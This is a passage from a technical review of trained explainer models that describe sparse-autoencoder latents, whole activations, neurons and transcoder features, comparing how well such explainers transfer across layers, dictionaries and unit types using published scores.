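If the activations have an average length of 500, the added vector has length 100. When $v$ is at right angles to an activation of length 500, adding the vector turns the activation by about 11 degrees. The formula of Karvonen and colleagues is the special case with one position and $\alpha = 1$, where the same calculation gives 45 degrees.

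Meng and colleagues freeze every layer up to and including the insertion layer and train only the later layers, the final normalization and the output weights. The frozen layers never process the inserted vector. Freezing them also preserves the activation space in which the SAE's directions are defined.

| | Li and colleagues | He and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vector enters | At the token embeddings | After the second layer | After the layer the SAE describes |
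| How it enters | In place of a token | Added at one placeholder | Added at the last four positions |
| Layers that process it | All | All but the first two | Only those after the SAE's layer |

Early insertion leaves more layers to process the vector and makes it practical to use one explainer for many layers. But a vector from layer 20 does not normally occur at the start of a model, so training has to adapt the early layers to it. Insertion at the source layer avoids this problem because the next layer already receives vectors of that kind, but a latent from a late layer then gets little further processing. In the study by Meng and colleagues, native explainers tended to score lower at later layers, although each layer also had its own SAE, and the latents from later layers may have been harder to describe.

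The three papers do not show which design is best, because they use different subject models, dictionaries and scores. Meng and colleagues considered a direct comparison with *SAEExplainer* but could not find public copies of its trained models and data. Some evidence suggests that small changes in the depth at which the vector is inserted matter. For an oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a narrower dataset, inserting the vector after the second layer instead of the first improved performance on one test by 11%.

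The exact strength seems less important. Meng and colleagues trained separate explainers at different strengths $\alpha$ and tested each on 1,000 unseen latents. Reference agreement was 50.6% at 0.1, 52.3% at 0.2 and 52.7% at 1, but fell to 18.9% at 0.01, where the signal was presumably too weak. Changing the prompt's wording, the positions or the insertion formula moved agreement by less than two points. They ran each variant only once, and sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, so these small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

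Each explainer used the same strength in training and testing, so the comparison with the untrained method isn't quite fair, though the trained explainers appear much less sensitive to scale. The results show that explainers can learn to work with many different strengths, but not how well an explainer works with a strength it wasn't trained on.

### Unseen latents and the nearest-neighbor test

A large dictionary contains many similar directions, some produced by feature splitting, so an explainer could score well on unseen latents just by repeating labels it memorized for similar ones.

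Li and colleagues tested how far this would get with a nearest-neighbor baseline:

$$\text{description}(v) = D\Big(\arg\max_{v_i \in \text{training set}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\Big)$$

Here $\langle v_i, v\rangle$ is the dot product of a training latent's direction and the new direction, and $D$ looks up the training latent's label. The search covers training latents from all layers, so it can find a near copy of a latent in an adjacent layer. The untrained baseline is Llama-3.1-8B with SelfIE's method. Li and colleagues tried five scales for each vector and kept the best result, so the baseline's scores are an upper bound on what a user would get.

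They tested all three methods on 1,550 latents of Llama-3.1-8B that were absent from the training data, 50 from each of 31 layers:

| Method | Judge similarity | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain itself | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The trained explainer beat the lookup by 17.7 points on judge similarity and 11.4 points on simulator score, so copying a single label can't account for its performance. With 0.8% of the training latents, it did about as well as the lookup did with all of them.

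Copied labels scored higher than the untrained model's own descriptions on judge similarity, but slightly lower on the simulator. Copied labels come from the same source as the references, so they have the right style and vocabulary, which may raise their judge similarity. The simulator does not reward style as such. Some of the trained explainer's 36-point lead over the untrained model in judge similarity is therefore probably due to learning the style of Neuronpedia labels. Its 8.7-point simulator lead is a more cautious estimate of what it learned about the latents, although the best-of-five rule makes this estimate a little too low.

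The pattern was the same with Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, but the scores were lower. An explainer built on Gemma 2 9B itself had a judge similarity of 43.5, compared with 32.4 for the lookup and 24.1 for the untrained model. An explainer built on the instruction-tuned version reached 57.1.

A lookup that copies one label is a rather weak form of memorization. An explainer could also blend the labels of several nearby training latents, which would give better descriptions without requiring much more understanding. Li and colleagues did not report a baseline that blends labels.

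Meng and colleagues also inserted two decoder directions at once, each at half the usual strength. Directions for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and directions for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". A single-label lookup could produce these only if the training set contained a latent for the combined idea. However, Meng and colleagues selected these examples and did not measure how often such combinations work.

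They also reversed the sign of some directions. The explainer described one latent as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", and with the sign reversed it described both as "lesson plan". The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, so the descriptions didn't shift in the same way simply because the vectors were nearly the same. A reversed latent has no correct description, since SAE latents are normally never negative. The descriptions stayed on the same topic, which suggests that the explainer was more sensitive to a vector's axis than to which way the vector points along it.

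*SAEExplainer* provides evidence from unseen latents that does not depend on reference labels. He and colleagues tested the explainer on two layers in each of three subject models, and its generative accuracy ranged from 26.6% to 58.4%. In all six cases, it was more accurate than the default Neuronpedia labels, its first training data, and the labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An explainer that only copied its training labels could hardly have outperformed them, but a later stage of preference training on measured activations produced much of the gain.

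He and colleagues also checked whether the explainer gives similar descriptions to unrelated latents. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the descriptions were for pairs of latents with very different decoder directions. Average similarity was 0.383 for *SAEExplainer*, 0.406 for the labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.475 for the default labels. The explainer therefore relied less on stock phrases than the labels it started from.

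### From latents to whole activations

All these tests use decoder directions, but this type of explainer can accept any vector of the right length. Li and colleagues applied the explainer they had trained on SAE latents to two other kinds of vector from the same subject model, without further training.

The first kind was the full activation (the entire residual-stream vector at some layer) at one token of a web text. The second was the difference between the activations for two related sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Subtraction removes what the sentences share and leaves the effect of changing the city.

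Neither kind of vector has a reference label, so only the simulator score is available. It needs a definition of when such a vector is "active". Li and colleagues use the dot product

$$a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle$$

where $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the subject model's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of text $x$. The value is high wherever the model's activation points in a similar direction to $v$. A good description of a full activation thus lets the simulator predict which other tokens have similar activations.

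| Method | Full activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on SAE latents | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Nearest neighbor among SAE latents | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Training on latents improved scores over the untrained model by 6.4 points for full activations and 11.0 points for differences, compared with 8.7 points for unseen latents. The standard errors are below one point, so the transfer is clearly real. The comparison has no native explainer trained on full activations or differences, so retained performance cannot be calculated.

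The raw scores are not comparable across kinds of vector. The trained explainer scored higher on full activations than on latents, but so did both baselines, which suggests that the dot products of full activations are easier to predict. The simulator may also have affected the scores, because it was trained on descriptions of SAE latents, so the vectors were unfamiliar to it too.

There are good reasons to think that a full activation is nevertheless a harder input. An SAE approximates an activation as a sum,

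$$h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} z_i w_i$$

where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector, $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $z_i$ its strength. A decoder direction is a single term of this sum. A full activation contains all of them at once: the current word, its grammatical role, the topic, the language and so on. One short phrase can't describe them all, and training on single latents gives the explainer no practice in choosing among them. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ is part of every activation and says nothing about this one.

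Each concept is also weaker. If 50 latents are active with equal strength and their directions are at right angles, each contributes a vector $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 14%, as long as the sum. Inserting the sum with the formula of Meng and colleagues at $\alpha = 0.2$ would give each concept an effective strength of about 0.03. Their explainers worked well at a strength of 0.1 but had lost most of their performance at 0.01. Real activations are less even, so the strongest concepts would be stronger than this. Explainers have successfully handled combinations of two directions, but a sum of dozens is much further from their training data.

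Subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and most of what the two sentences share, but it gives the terms that belong to the subtracted sentence a negative sign. An explainer trained on decoder directions has been given only added concepts, never contrasts such as "Paris rather than Rome". If it mainly recognizes the axis and ignores the sign, as the reversal examples suggest, it would describe differences badly. This may partly explain why the score for differences is only 32.0, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

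Karvonen and colleagues trained their explainer directly on full activations, with tasks such as answering questions about a hidden system prompt, classifying a text and predicting the words just before or after an activation. At test time, the user asks a specific question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The question specifies which part of the activation matters, so the explainer doesn't have to summarize everything in one phrase.

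Their oracles also transferred to differences between two models' activations, although they were not trained on such differences. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, risky extreme sports or bad medical advice. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and gave the oracle the result. A second model then predicted the topic of the fine-tuning from the oracle's answer. The predictions received an average grade of 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the domain of the fine-tuning. An existing method designed for such differences got the same average, but its steering strength had to be tuned for each task. The grade depends on the second model as well as the oracle, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the oracle describes the differences.

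It is less clear whether training on latents helps with reading activations in general. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding SAE latents to their training data but left them out because the results were mixed.

There is also little evidence about transfer from activations to latents. He and colleagues used Activation Oracles as a baseline on SAE latents, and their generative accuracy was 0.7 to 8 points below that of the default labels. This would count as partial transfer if the oracles had never been trained on latents. But Karvonen and colleagues trained no oracle for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma 2 27B, two of the three subject models, so at least some of the oracles must have been new, and their training data may have included latents.

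### Another dictionary on the same layer

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model have decoder directions in the same activation space, so an explainer that reads vectors can process latents from either without an adapter. Its descriptions may not be equally good for both, since the two SAEs may divide that space into different concepts.

Meng and colleagues tested this with their layer-16 explainer for Gemma 3 27B, which they had trained on latents from the dictionary of about 262,000 latents. They applied it without further training to the dictionary of about 65,000 latents from the same layer.

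Each dictionary has three test sets, built from latents that passed the quality filter. The filter's judge model graded how consistent a latent's exemplars are and how specific its label is, each from 1 to 5, and counted how many exemplars match the label. The "train standard" requires both grades to be at least 4 and at least 87.5% of the exemplars to match. The "gold standard" requires both grades to be 5, with the same share of matches.

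- Global Train-Standard has 1,000 latents from across the dictionary that meet the train standard.
- Global Gold has 1,000 latents from across the dictionary that meet the gold standard.
- Low-Index Gold has 200 latents that meet the gold standard and come from the beginning of the dictionary.

A latent's position in the dictionary matters because these are Matryoshka SAEs. The order of latents is arbitrary in an ordinary SAE, but a Matryoshka SAE is trained so that the first part of the dictionary can reconstruct activations reasonably well by itself, and larger parts do so better. Low-index latents therefore tend to represent common, general concepts, and later ones add detail.

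| Test set | 262k dictionary (used in training) | 65k dictionary (unseen) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Train-Standard | 52.3% | 64.4% | +12.1 |
| Low-Index Gold | 80.5% | 56.5% | −24.0 |
| Global Gold | 56.1% | 65.9% | +9.8 |

The values are reference agreement. All three changes are more than four times their sampling error, so none is likely to be due to chance in selecting the latents. Meng and colleagues conclude that the explainer isn't tied to the dictionary it was trained on. That seems right, because an untrained Gemma 3 27B had an agreement of at most 2.5% on the 262k test sets. Meng and colleagues don't explain why two scores rise and one falls.

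Dictionary size probably explains much of the two increases. A dictionary with a quarter as many latents can represent fewer rare and finely split concepts, so a latent drawn from anywhere in it is likely to be broader. Broad latents are easier to describe, and the judge accepts a description that is a subset or superset of the reference. The 262k results fit this explanation, since the low-index latents there scored 24 points higher than gold-standard latents from the whole dictionary.

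This makes the fall on Low-Index Gold more surprising. In the 65k dictionary, the low-index latents scored 9 points below the global ones. The beginning of the smaller dictionary may contain a different mix of latents. If those latents are very general, they may be hard to summarize in a short phrase even when their exemplars look consistent.

Another possibility is that the explainer had learned something specific to the low-index part of the 262k dictionary. Meng and colleagues argue that extra exposure to low-index latents is unlikely to explain why the explainer learned them so quickly, because they sampled the training latents from the whole dictionary. But they also observed that latents which pass the quality filter are more concentrated at low indices, so a random sample of filtered latents would contain a disproportionate number of low-index ones. If the explainer had learned something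 specific to that region, some of the advantage would disappear in a dictionary where the corresponding latents are different. Agreement on Low-Index Gold was already 74.0% after training on 1,500 latents, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The two columns are not directly comparable because they contain different latents with different labels, so a difference between them combines the effect of transfer with the difficulty of the test. The higher scores therefore do not show that the explainer works better on a dictionary it has never seen, nor does the lower score prove that transfer failed on low-index latents. Isolating the effect of transfer would require the score of a native explainer trained on the 65k dictionary. If that explainer scored 80% on Global Train-Standard, the transferred explainer's retained performance would be about 0.80, with a floor of 2%. If it scored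 64.4%, the same as the transferred explainer, retained performance would be 1.

The evaluation also lacks a nearest-neighbor baseline, which would give each test latent the label of its closest training latent. This baseline matters more here than for unseen latents from the same dictionary. Meng and colleagues kept training and test latents separate within the 262k dictionary, but two SAEs trained on the same activations are likely to learn many of the same directions. Some test latents in the 65k dictionary may therefore be close copies of training latents in the 262k dictionary, and the explainer could describe them correctly from memorized labels. Researchers could check this by measuring each test latent's cosine similarity to its closest training latent and reporting agreement separately for close and distant cases, alongside the baseline's score. High agreement on the distant cases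 would be much stronger evidence that the explainer can read a new dictionary.

Both dictionaries also come from Google's Gemma Scope 2 release and use the same type of training objective and the same sparsity setting. Meng and colleagues leave open the case of an SAE with a different architecture or sparsity, which could divide the layer into units less like those the explainer was trained on.

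## From one layer to another

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer describe the same activations, but a direction may change meaning from one layer to another. Between layer 16 and layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, the model applies fifteen more rounds of attention and MLP computation. An explainer for layer 16 can accept a direction from layer 31 without an adapter, because every layer of a model uses vectors with the same number of entries, but its description may be wrong.

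The structure of the residual stream gives some reason for optimism. If $f_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, the activation at a later layer $m$ is

$$h_m = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m} f_k(h_{k-1})$$

The activation at layer $m$ is the sum of the earlier activation $h_\ell$ and the outputs of the layers in between. If $h_\ell$ has a component in the direction for coffee, that component is still present at layer $m$ unless one of those layers cancels it. An SAE trained on layer $m$ may then learn nearly the same direction for coffee as one trained on layer $\ell$. But the layers in between can also move a concept to another direction or compute concepts that weren't present at layer $\ell$.

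Small changes to a concept's direction add up over many layers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 between neighboring layers, and that each layer changes it in a new way. The similarity is then 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.21 after 30. Neighboring layers could share most of their directions while the first and last layers share very few, so findings about nearby layers are weak evidence about distant ones.

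Researchers can study explainers and layers in three ways, and only the last measures transfer:

| Training | Testing | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| One explainer on labeled latents from all layers | Unseen latents from the same layers | Li and colleagues |
| A separate explainer for each layer | Unseen latents from that explainer's own layer | Meng and colleagues |
| One explainer on some layers | Latents from other layers | None in either of these papers |

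### One explainer for all layers

Li and colleagues include the layer number in the prompt of their all-layer explainer for Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the explainer uses this number, they generated 10 tokens for each of 100 test prompts, once with the correct number, once with no number and once with a wrong one. 77.3% of the tokens stayed the same when the number was removed, and 75.2% when it was wrong.

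Li and colleagues consider these figures conservative, since a paraphrase counts as a change even if it means the same thing, but stock phrases push the figures up. Two descriptions that both begin "phrases related to" share several tokens even if the latents have nothing in common, and there is no baseline for how many tokens the descriptions of unrelated latents share. There are also no judge scores for the altered prompts, so it is unclear whether the changed tokens made the descriptions worse. The safest conclusion is that the layer number has little influence on what this explainer writes.

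Li and colleagues suggest that the explainer may not need the layer number because SAE directions from all layers lie in roughly the same space. Another explanation is that it can infer the layer from the vector. Models can learn to do something similar. In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to name the token and layers that an activation came from, given the activation and the original text, and it was exactly right in 98.7% of cases.

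That task was easier in some ways than recognizing the layer of a latent. The model only had to choose among four blocks of eight layers, and it received whole activations. These include a constant part, $b_{\text{dec}}$, which a decoder direction lacks and which could reveal the layer. The result therefore shows that the second explanation is possible, but not that it is true. The wrong-number test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because an explainer would ignore a wrong number in both cases.

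The nearest-neighbor baseline provides more direct evidence about the directions. It can search for the most similar training latent in every layer or only in the test latent's own layer. Li and colleagues state that searching all layers works better for Llama, but they report a score only for that version (58.5, as given earlier). Adding other layers to the search could not improve the copied labels if their directions had unrelated meanings, so at least some latents must have a closer match in another layer, with a label that fits.

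For Gemma 2 9B, the two searches perform about equally well, with a judge similarity of 32.4 across all layers and 33.1 within the layer, each with a standard error of about 0.8. This tie is harder to interpret. Matches from other layers may have been as good as those from the same layer, or the layers may have such different directions that the closest match nearly always came from the same layer and both searches returned the same labels. The share of test latents whose closest match lies in another layer would distinguish these cases, and the distance between a latent's layer and its match's layer would show how far the similarity extends. A large benefit from neighboring layers would be equally consistent with the gradual drift in the invented example and with a single space for the whole model.

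### A separate explainer for each layer

Meng and colleagues trained separate explainers for four layers in each of three sizes of Gemma 3, using 12,000 latents per explainer. The table gives reference agreement on 1,000 unseen latents (Global Train-Standard). Since they insert each vector at the layer it came from, the table also shows how many layers remain to process it. The last column divides each score by that of the earliest layer tested in the same model.

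| Model | Layer | Layers left after insertion | Reference agreement | Relative to earliest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 45 | 48.1% | 1.00 |
| | 31 | 30 | 39.4% | 0.82 |
| | 40 | 21 | 40.3% | 0.84 |
| | 53 | 8 | 24.5% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 24 | 32.9% | 1.00 |
| | 17 | 16 | 29.4% | 0.89 |
| | 22 | 11 | 21.9% | 0.67 |
| | 29 | 4 | 11.2% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 18 | 19.6% | 1.00 |
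| | 13 | 12 | 18.7% | 0.95 |
| | 17 | 8 | 8.9% | 0.45 |
| | 22 | 3 | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Scores fall with depth in all three models, except between layers 31 and 40, where the difference is within sampling error. Less processing after a late insertion could explain the decline, and so could differences between the latents. Meng and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The share of the earliest layer's score that an explainer kept fits the number of remaining layers fairly well. Every explainer with at least 12 layers left kept 82% or more, while those with 11 or fewer kept at most 67%. The other two test sets show the same division, although the percentages differ. Relative depth is a worse guide, because explainers about 65% of the way through each model kept 84% in the 27B model (21 layers left), 67% in the 4B model (11 left) and 45% in the 1B model (8 left).

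This is a pattern in twelve single runs, noticed after the fact, so it is suggestive at best. Late insertion also leaves fewer layers to train, so the explainer may have too few trainable weights rather than too few processing steps. A layer with few layers after it is also close to the model's output, where latents may differ in kind.

A shortage of training labels doesn't explain the drop. With four times as many labels, the explainer for layer 29 of the 4B model improved only from 11.2% to 14.1%, far below the 32.9% for layer 9 with the smaller training set.

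The late latents don't seem to have less coherent exemplars either. Every test latent passed the quality filter. In the 1B and 4B models, the last layer tested was the only one that supplied the full 48,000 qualifying training latents, while the middle layers, 13 and 17, had too few for a training set of 24,000. These numbers also depend on how many latents had a label on Neuronpedia, but they are evidence against the idea that late layers contain few latents with a clear pattern.

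Late latents could still be harder to describe from their directions alone. For example, a latent might be active on "New" in "New York". Its label would describe the word "New", but in a late layer its direction might mainly make "York" more likely as the next token. A text-reading explainer would be given the word "New", while a vector-reading explainer would have to infer it from "York".

For comparison, Choi and colleagues described neurons with an explainer that reads exemplars and needs no insertion, so it has the same amount of processing available for every unit. The simulator scores of its descriptions fall from layer 1 to layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then rise again, so units in that model evidently don't become steadily harder to describe from text in deeper layers. However, MLP neurons may differ from SAE latents in this respect, and the kind of mismatch in the "New York"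 example would not affect an explainer that reads text.

A more decisive experiment would vary the source of the latents and the insertion point separately. For Gemma 3 27B, it would need two new explainers, each trained on the kind of latent and the insertion point in its cell:

| | Inserted after layer 16 | Inserted after layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents from layer 16 | 48.1% | Not tested |
| Latents from layer 53 | Not tested | 24.5% |

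If agreement for the layer-53 latents rose to nearly 48% with early insertion, the main problem would be the lack of later layers. If it stayed near 24.5%, the main problem would be the latents themselves. A mismatch between source and insertion point might lower both new scores, since the layers after 16 don't normally receive vectors from layer 53. Training only the last eight layers of another explainer, with layer-16 latents inserted after layer 16, would show whether the number of trained layers matters separately from the number of layers the vector passes through.

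Li and colleagues' existing scores for 50 test latents per layer would help. Every vector gets the same amount of processing in their explainer, so a decline in the scores with depth would have to come from the latents or from how well their directions suit early insertion. The standard error would be about 5 points for a single layer but below 2 for a third of the layers together, which is small enough to detect a decline like the one in Gemma.

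### Which layers are best for whole activations

Activation oracles also separate the source layer from the insertion point. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on activations from different source layers but always inserted the activations after the second layer. They scored the oracles on eleven tests, such as finding a secret word and describing the subject model's reasoning without inventing details. Oracles trained on layer 22, about 62% of the way through the subject model, scored highest, and those trained on layer 18 scored 0.025 lower. By comparison, the original training recipe scored 0.244 and the final one, with all their changes, scored 0.435.

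With a fixed insertion point, the best source layer was past the middle, whereas in the Gemma experiments the earliest layer was best. We would expect this difference if much of the decline in Gemma came from having few layers remaining. But the oracles answer questions about whole activations, and later activations may contain more of the reasoning that the questions concern. Later decoder directions don't have this advantage, because a decoder direction represents one latent at any depth.

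Bauer and colleagues also gave an oracle activations from five consecutive layers, 21 to 25, for the same text. This added about 0.05, apparently also compared with layer 18. The gain was largest on tests that compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Extra layers can slow training because they lengthen the oracle's input. Bauer and colleagues think a single layer at about 65% depth gives most of the benefit.

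Some of the gain may come from having more vectors rather than more layers. In the same study, hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations the oracle received from different token positions. A fair control would give an oracle five times as many positions from layer 22 alone.

An explainer trained on several layers together may fail when it receives only one, as *DeViL* demonstrated in image networks. Its explainer turns activations from several layers into a caption. When every training example included all the layers, the explainer's score on CIDEr, which compares generated captions with human ones, was 82.6 with all the layers but 4.7 with the last layer alone. It failed because it had never received the last layer without the others. Randomly leaving out layers during training raised the score for the last layer alone to 73.7. An oracle trained only on groups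 of five layers might have a similar problem with one layer. The Llama explainer of Li and colleagues would not, because it gets one latent from one layer at a time.

### Testing on a layer absent from training

Karvonen and colleagues come close to testing unseen layers, because they trained their oracles on only a few depths. They took a third of their training activations from each of 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject model, and gave the layer number in the prompt. But their main evaluations tested new tasks with activations from 50% depth, which the oracles had seen in training. Their oracle for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used activations from a single middle layer. Bauer and colleagues' layer sweep doesn't test unseen layers either, since they trained new oracles for the layers they compared.

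Researchers could test transfer to an unseen layer without training a new explainer. Neuronpedia had no labels for layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, so Li and colleagues did not train their explainer on that layer's latents. Researchers could use it to describe those latents and measure the simulator score or generative accuracy of the descriptions. Success would be encouraging but not very surprising, because the explainer was trained on latents from layers 2 and 4.

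Researchers could test transfer over a longer distance with the Gemma explainers by giving layer-31 directions to the layer-16 explainer and inserting them after layer 16. Meng and colleagues already have the score of a native layer-31 explainer, 39.4%, and the labels of the closest layer-16 latents would provide a nearest-neighbor floor. The transferred explainer could beat the native one, since its vectors would pass through 45 layers instead of 30. That result would show that the meaning of the directions largely carries over and that the native explainer had too few layers left to process its vectors.

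If the directions had shifted too far for direct use, an adapter might help. Meng and colleagues fitted adapters between different models, and the same kind could be trained to predict a model's layer-16 activation from its layer-31 activation. But training wouldn't push the adapter to preserve a concept that the model computes only after layer 16, because that concept doesn't help predict the earlier activation. The adapter would tend to shrink the concept's direction, and the insertion formula would then scale up whatever was left, which might be mostly noise. The adapter might therefore work well for concepts that both layers represent and badly for those that only layer 31 represents.

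The most informative test would be to retrain the all-layer explainer without a block of consecutive layers, say 12 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, and then test it on each of them. If the explainer uses a space common to all layers, it should do about as well on layer 16 as on layer 12. If it depends on labels from nearby layers, its scores should be lowest in the middle of the block, and a wider block would show how quickly they fall with distance. Explainers whose backbone has a different vector size from the subject model would need an extra step, because Li and colleagues train a separate projection into the explainer for each layer, and the omitted layers would have none.

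## From neurons to sparse autoencoder latents and transcoder features

An SAE latent from another layer still detects a direction in the residual stream and helps reconstruct that stream, whereas neurons and transcoder features respond to one vector and contribute to another. An explainer trained on one type of unit may therefore fail on another, even in the same layer of the same subject model.

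No published study appears to have trained an explainer on one type of unit and measured how well it describes another. The available evidence is a set of comparisons between unit types that used general-purpose models to describe the units, plus one brief remark about an unsuccessful attempt with trained explainers. The main reason to expect failures is how the units work.

### What each type of unit reads and writes

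A unit reads a vector if its activation depends on that vector, and it writes a direction if it adds a multiple of that direction to some output. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two terms. In Llama and Qwen models, neuron $i$ has the activation introduced earlier,

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(w_i^1\cdot x)\,(w_i^2\cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP. Gemma models use GELU, a similar smooth function, in place of SiLU. The neuron writes $a_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is one column of the MLP's last matrix, the down-projection. If the two dot products are 3 and −4, for example, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the neuron adds about $-11.4\,d_i$ to the MLP's output.

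The two weight vectors make it unclear which direction a neuron reads. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strong activations have a simple answer. For a large positive $s$, SiLU($s$) and GELU($s$) are both close to $s$, so the activation changes fastest along

$$\nabla_x a_i \approx (w_i^2\cdot x)\,w_i^1 + (w_i^1\cdot x)\,w_i^2$$

Strong activations nearly always have a positive first dot product. If the two dot products are also similar in size, this gradient points along $w_i^2 + w_i^1$ when the activation is positive and along $w_i^2 - w_i^1$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one that reads the sum of the weight vectors and writes $d_i$, and one that reads the difference and writes $-d_i$.

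An SAE latent has the activation $z_i = f(e_i\cdot h + b_i)$, where $h$ is the residual stream and $e_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights. It adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction of $h$, where $d_i$ is now the latent's decoder direction. Training should bring $e_i\cdot d_i$ close to 1, so a latent responds to its own decoder direction. This is because adding $c\,d_i$ to $h$ raises the latent's activation by $c\,(e_i\cdot d_i)$, and the activation has to rise by about $c$ to reconstruct that part of $h$.

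A transcoder feature instead takes the MLP's input $x$, and its encoder must detect whatever in $x$ causes the MLP to add $d_i$ to its output. The input need not already contain $d_i$, so $e_i\cdot d_i$ can be zero or negative.

A cross-layer transcoder also reads one MLP's input, but it learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs as well, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. A feature that reads at layer $\ell$ has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to:

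$$z_i d_i^{(\ell)},\; z_i d_i^{(\ell+1)},\; \dots$$

In a 26-layer model, a feature of the first layer has 26 of them.

| Unit | Reads | Writes to | Sign of activation | Directions written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP neuron | MLP input | MLP output | Positive or negative | One, in either sign |
| Residual-stream SAE latent | Residual stream | Reconstruction of the residual stream | Zero or positive | One |
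| Transcoder feature | MLP input | Predicted MLP output | Zero or positive | One |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | MLP input | Predicted outputs of this MLP and later ones | Zero or positive | One per layer |

### How the exemplars differ

A text-reading explainer is not affected by what a unit writes, so it should have trouble with a new type of unit only if the unit's exemplars form patterns that were rare in the training data.

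Polysemantic neurons can produce such a difference. In Gemma 3 4B, the Russian word for "red" activates one neuron that also responds to "transparent" and another that responds to various color words. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that combine a few neurons and respond specifically to red. An explainer trained on neurons may describe such narrow features too broadly.

They also compared neurons and transcoder features with a sorting test. A judge model received ten excerpts for each of two units and decided which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the ten excerpts were the ones that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activation. An explainer trained on the strongest excerpts, like the neuron explainer of Choi and colleagues, should therefore do better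 on transcoder features than one trained on excerpts of all strengths.

Even the strongest excerpts can follow unfamiliar patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the unit that best detected each pair. The chosen transcoder feature's strongest excerpt contained the pair for 75.6% of pairs, compared with almost none for neurons. This figure depends heavily on the transcoder, since an ordinary one for Qwen 3 4B reached only 2.6%. An explainer trained on neurons would have had little practice with units that detect word pairs and might mention only one of the two words.

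Other transcoder features closely resemble neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with neurons in the same layers. They counted a match when the directions a feature reads from and writes to both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. The table shows the share of matching features two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, for transcoders with about 262,000 features.

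| Subject model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Matches were much less common in early layers. Transfer between neurons and transcoder features may therefore depend on depth, and on whether researchers sample test features uniformly from the dictionary or in proportion to how often they are active. The matches are also imperfect. A cosine similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, and in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B the typical matching feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

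These pairs would make a good test of a text-reading explainer. Researchers could give it the exemplars of a neuron and of the matching feature, then compare the scores of the two descriptions. Because the two units respond to similar text, a difference in score would be less likely to come from their subject matter than it would with random neurons and features.

### Easier units can hide a loss

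Some unit types are easier to describe than others, which can make a transferred explainer appear better or worse than it is. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) measured this difference between transcoder features and the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It used the procedure of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 70B writes the descriptions without special training.

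The same model then used each description in two tests. In detection, it decided whether an excerpt activated the unit. In fuzzing, it decided whether the marked tokens in an excerpt were the ones on which the unit was active. Half of the excerpts activated the unit, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Most of the transcoders were skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the features don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation.

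| Subject model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The skip connection doesn't explain the advantage, because a Pythia-160M transcoder without one also scored 78.7% on detection and 85.4% on fuzzing. The descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activation levels.

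A model with no training on either unit type gained 7.7 points in detection accuracy when it moved from the SAE latents of Llama 3.2 1B to the skip transcoder's features. If a trained explainer gained only 3 points from the same move, its transfer would be imperfect, because it would have lost part of its advantage over that model.

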